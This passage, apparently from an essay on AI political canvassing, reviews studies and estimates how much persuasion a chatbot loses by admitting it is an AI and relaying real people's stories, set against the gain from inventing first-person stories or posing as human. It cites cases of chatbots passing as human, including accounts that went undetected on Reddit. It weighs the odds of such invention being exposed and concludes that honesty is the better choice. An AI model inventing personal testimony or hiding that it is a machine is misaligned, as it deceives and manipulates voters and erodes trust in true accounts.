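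The first-person group was significantly more likely to talk with the counsellor on any given day and enjoyed the stories more. Few people in either group seem to have felt deceived. After the first conversation, participants rated the counsellor's dishonesty at 1.69 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, and the groups did not differ significantly.

But the extra conversations did not make the counsellor more effective. The people who heard about the friend walked significantly more steps. The researchers suggest that people may have taken the advice less seriously because the character was more lifelike. With 13 people in each group, a few keen walkers could also have caused this difference. A campaign that measures only how long people chat could mistake engagement for persuasion.

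The friend was also invented, since an animated character has no friends. The experiment therefore shows what telling a false story in the first person adds, but not what a campaign loses by switching to a true story.

A 2016 study by Nasihati Gilani, Sheetz and colleagues, *What Kind of Stories Should a Virtual Human Swap?*, came closer to the story-trading of deep canvassing. Sixty people each talked with two characters, Arnold and Arron. They asked each character ten ice-breaker questions, heard a story in reply to each one, and then answered the same question themselves. Arnold's stories were about himself, and Arron's were about an acquaintance.

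For a third of the participants, both characters spoke openly as computer-generated beings. When asked about celebrities, this version of Arnold said he had talked with the football player Hines Ward and couldn't get an autograph, but still had the conversation log. The human version of Arnold had queued for Ward's signature on a football.

Participants felt slightly more rapport with Arnold than with Arron (3.61 against 3.42 on a five-point scale), but this advantage appeared only when the characters claimed human lives. They also said they shared more personal information with Arnold (3.92 against 3.65) and rated him more trustworthy (3.95 against 3.55). Neither of these two differences depended detectably on whether he claimed to be human. Participants were also not significantly more likely to tell a story in return when a character claimed a human life.

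So an AI might gain a little from speaking in the first person about its real existence as a program. The evidence is thin, though, and includes no measure of persuasion. Arnold always told the first-person stories, so participants may just have liked him better. They also rated each character on 30 personality traits, and one or two differences would probably look significant by chance.

Nasihati Gilani and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a robot exercise coach for adolescents presented itself either as a robot or as a traveller from another planet. The researchers found no difference in how participants rated it or how active they were.

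### How large a loss could the video trial have missed?

The best evidence on persuasion is still Experiment 2, in which canvassers showed a stranger's story on video, with or without trading stories of their own. Both versions had an effect of d = 0.08, so the best estimate of what trading stories added is zero. The uncertainty in that estimate depends on its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate from the true value.

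Experiment 1 gives a rough figure for the standard error. The full and short conversations differed by 0.06, with a t-statistic of 2.57. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, so the standard error was about 0.06/2.57, or 0.023.

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. Both trials divided voters into three roughly equal groups, but 1,578 voters answered the first survey after the visit in Experiment 1, against 1,044 in Experiment 2. The standard error in Experiment 2 should therefore be √(1,578/1,044), or 1.23, times as large, or about 0.029. That agrees with the separate surveys, where estimates of 0.07 were statistically significant and one of 0.05 was not.

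The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, runs from about −0.057 to 0.057. It ranges from the canvassers' own stories making the conversations less persuasive to their omission removing 0.057 of the 0.08 effect, or about 70%. Both versions' effects are rounded, which could shift the interval by up to 0.01.

A loss that large would be surprising, because it lies at the edge of the interval. If leaving out the personal stories really reduced the effect by 0.04, or half, a trial of this size would show no loss about one time in twelve. If it reduced the effect by 0.02, the trial would show no loss about one time in four. Narrowing the interval to ±0.02 would take about eight times as many voters.

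Experiment 1 suggests a similar limit on the loss. Leaving out all the stories removed about 75% of the effect, and an AI that relays a well-chosen story should do at least as well as a canvasser who tells none, assuming it is no worse at the rest of the conversation. The interval from Experiment 2 covers only the loss of the speaker's own stories, because human canvassers still held the conversations.

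### Does it matter who wrote the story?

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had 254 people read one of two stories of about 200 words. They randomly labelled the story as human-written or AI-written, or gave no author. The label had no reliable effect on how creative or original people found the story, how much they enjoyed it or whether they would recommend it.

A null result from 254 people doesn't rule out a large effect. If the three groups were the same size, the margin of error on a difference between two of them would be about 0.3 standard deviations, nearly four times the whole effect of deep canvassing. Enjoying a short story is also different from being persuaded by one.

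The label did change how much work people thought had gone into the story. They typically guessed 148 minutes for a story labelled as human-written, far longer than for one labelled as AI-written. Effort may matter more in canvassing than in fiction, because a volunteer who gives up an afternoon to knock on doors shows that the cause matters to her, while a chatbot doesn't show this by having its thousandth conversation of the day.

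Readers can judge AI writing more harshly when they expect a text to come from someone who cares. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) reports how people responded after learning how much of a text an AI had written, with 103 comments about a lack of human effort, 71 about a loss of human touch, and 69 that were positive about AI. Complaints about effort became more severe as the AI's share of the text rose. In emotional or personal contexts, readers often felt that AI authorship violated social expectations.

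An account of a mother's deportation is that kind of text, so one written by a chatbot will probably lose more from the label than Todasco and Cesare's short stories did. A chatbot can avoid most of that loss by quoting a daughter's own account, because the daughter is the author.

Manuvinakurike, Velicer and Bickmore (2014) tested something close to this in *Automated Indexing of Internet Stories for Health Behavior Change*. They collected 260 weight-loss stories that people had posted online, then gave each of 103 participants two of them, either as text or through an animated character. Participants' confidence in their ability to lose weight rose by about the same amount with both formats.

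The choice of story mattered more. Participants gained more confidence when an algorithm matched accounts to their readiness to change, age, gender, education and race than when it picked at random. A campaign might recover some of the lost persuasive effect by matching true stories to voters. In politics, though, such matching can give voters a distorted picture of the group the stories are about. This experiment didn't include invented stories, so it can't show whether true ones persuade less.

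### What does it cost to be known as a machine?

The experiment with Nicole, the invented teacher, is the most direct test. Posing as human could have accounted for at most about 18% of the chatbots' effect right after the conversation. Chen and colleagues also cite three papers from 2025 that found similarly small effects of authorship labels, including *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* by Gallegos and colleagues.

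This result calls for caution because some participants may have guessed that Nicole was a chatbot. If half of the participants did, the two groups in effect differed only half as much as intended, and the largest advantage consistent with the results would be about 36%.

The other concern is that labels probably matter less for arguments than for stories. An argument about how students get legal status is as good from a machine as from a teacher, but a personal story is testimony, so its force depends partly on the witness. The chatbots in this experiment seem to have relied mostly on explanations and rebuttals, so an AI label could reduce persuasion more in a conversation built around someone's experience.

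### A range for the total loss

The table combines these estimates for a chatbot that says it is an AI and relays a real person's story in that person's words. Each loss is a share of the effect a canvasser who tells personal stories would have, and the last column multiplies the remaining share by the canvassers' d of 0.08.

| Case | Lost by not telling its own story | Lost by being known as an AI | Effect kept | Equivalent d |
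|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.08 |
| Cautious | 25% | 10% | 68% | 0.05 |
| Pessimistic | 50% | 18% | 41% | 0.03 |

The 25% and 50% correspond to losses of 0.02 and 0.04 in the video trial. The 18% is the most that the Nicole experiment allows right after the conversation, and the 10% is simply a little more than half of that. The table also rests on several assumptions:

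- Results from human canvassers and from chatbots can be combined, although no experiment has tested them together.
- The two losses are independent, so the shares that remain can be multiplied. In the cautious case, 75% of 90% is 68%.
- Human authorship costs nothing, because the chatbot uses the person's own words.
- A chatbot that invented its stories would do as well as a canvasser telling true ones, which may be too generous to the inventor.

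An honest AI most plausibly gives up between none and a third of the persuasive effect, since the best estimate for each part is zero. A loss of around 60% is possible, but only if both experiments missed a fairly large effect. The loss could be larger still if listeners value a personal story much less when a machine relays it, which none of these experiments tested.

The 4.7-point rise in strong support for legal status for immigrants who came as children amounts to 470 more strong supporters for every 10,000 voters who answered the door. If the same proportions held for a chatbot, it would gain about 320 in the cautious case and about 190 in the pessimistic case. This also requires people to be as willing to talk to a chatbot as to a canvasser, and the Meta advertisements suggest they aren't.

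### What does it cost to be found out?

An invented story can also lose support if listeners learn that it was invented. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), participants read stories of parents' experiences and then learned that an AI had generated them. Some were surprised because the stories had seemed realistic. One disliked it "when AI pretends to be a human and shares human experiences", and another found the stories less credible.

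Others were more forgiving. One participant now saw the stories "as examples instead of real parent experiences". But these comments come from study participants, who had little reason to feel betrayed, and they don't show how far anyone's opinion moved. Voters who had confided in a campaign's chatbot would probably be angrier, and the campaign's opponents would make sure many more people heard about it.

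Suppose a chatbot that invents personal stories wins 470 strong supporters and an honest one wins 320, as in the cautious case. If exposure wipes out the first chatbot's gains and does no other harm, inventing stories wins more supporters on average only when the chance of exposure is below 32%, which is also the share of the effect that the honest chatbot gives up. If exposure also turns another 470 supporters against the campaign, the limit falls to 16%. If honesty loses no supporters, as the best estimates suggest, any chance of exposure makes inventing stories the worse choice.

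A chatbot that invents stories is more likely to be exposed than a canvasser who embellishes, because it talks to many more people. If each of 10,000 voters has a one in 10,000 chance of catching it and telling a journalist, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Two neighbours might compare their conversations and find that the same Miguel works in construction in one and washes dishes in the other. However, no user seems to have caught the Zurich accounts on Reddit. A campaign that keeps quiet might go undetected for longer, although its logs and its current or former staff can still expose it.

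A campaign whose chatbot invents stories would also harm campaigns that tell true ones. Voters who learn that a chatbot made up the immigrants in its stories will have reason to doubt another chatbot that plays a recording of a real immigrant, and perhaps a human canvasser who talks about her own mother.
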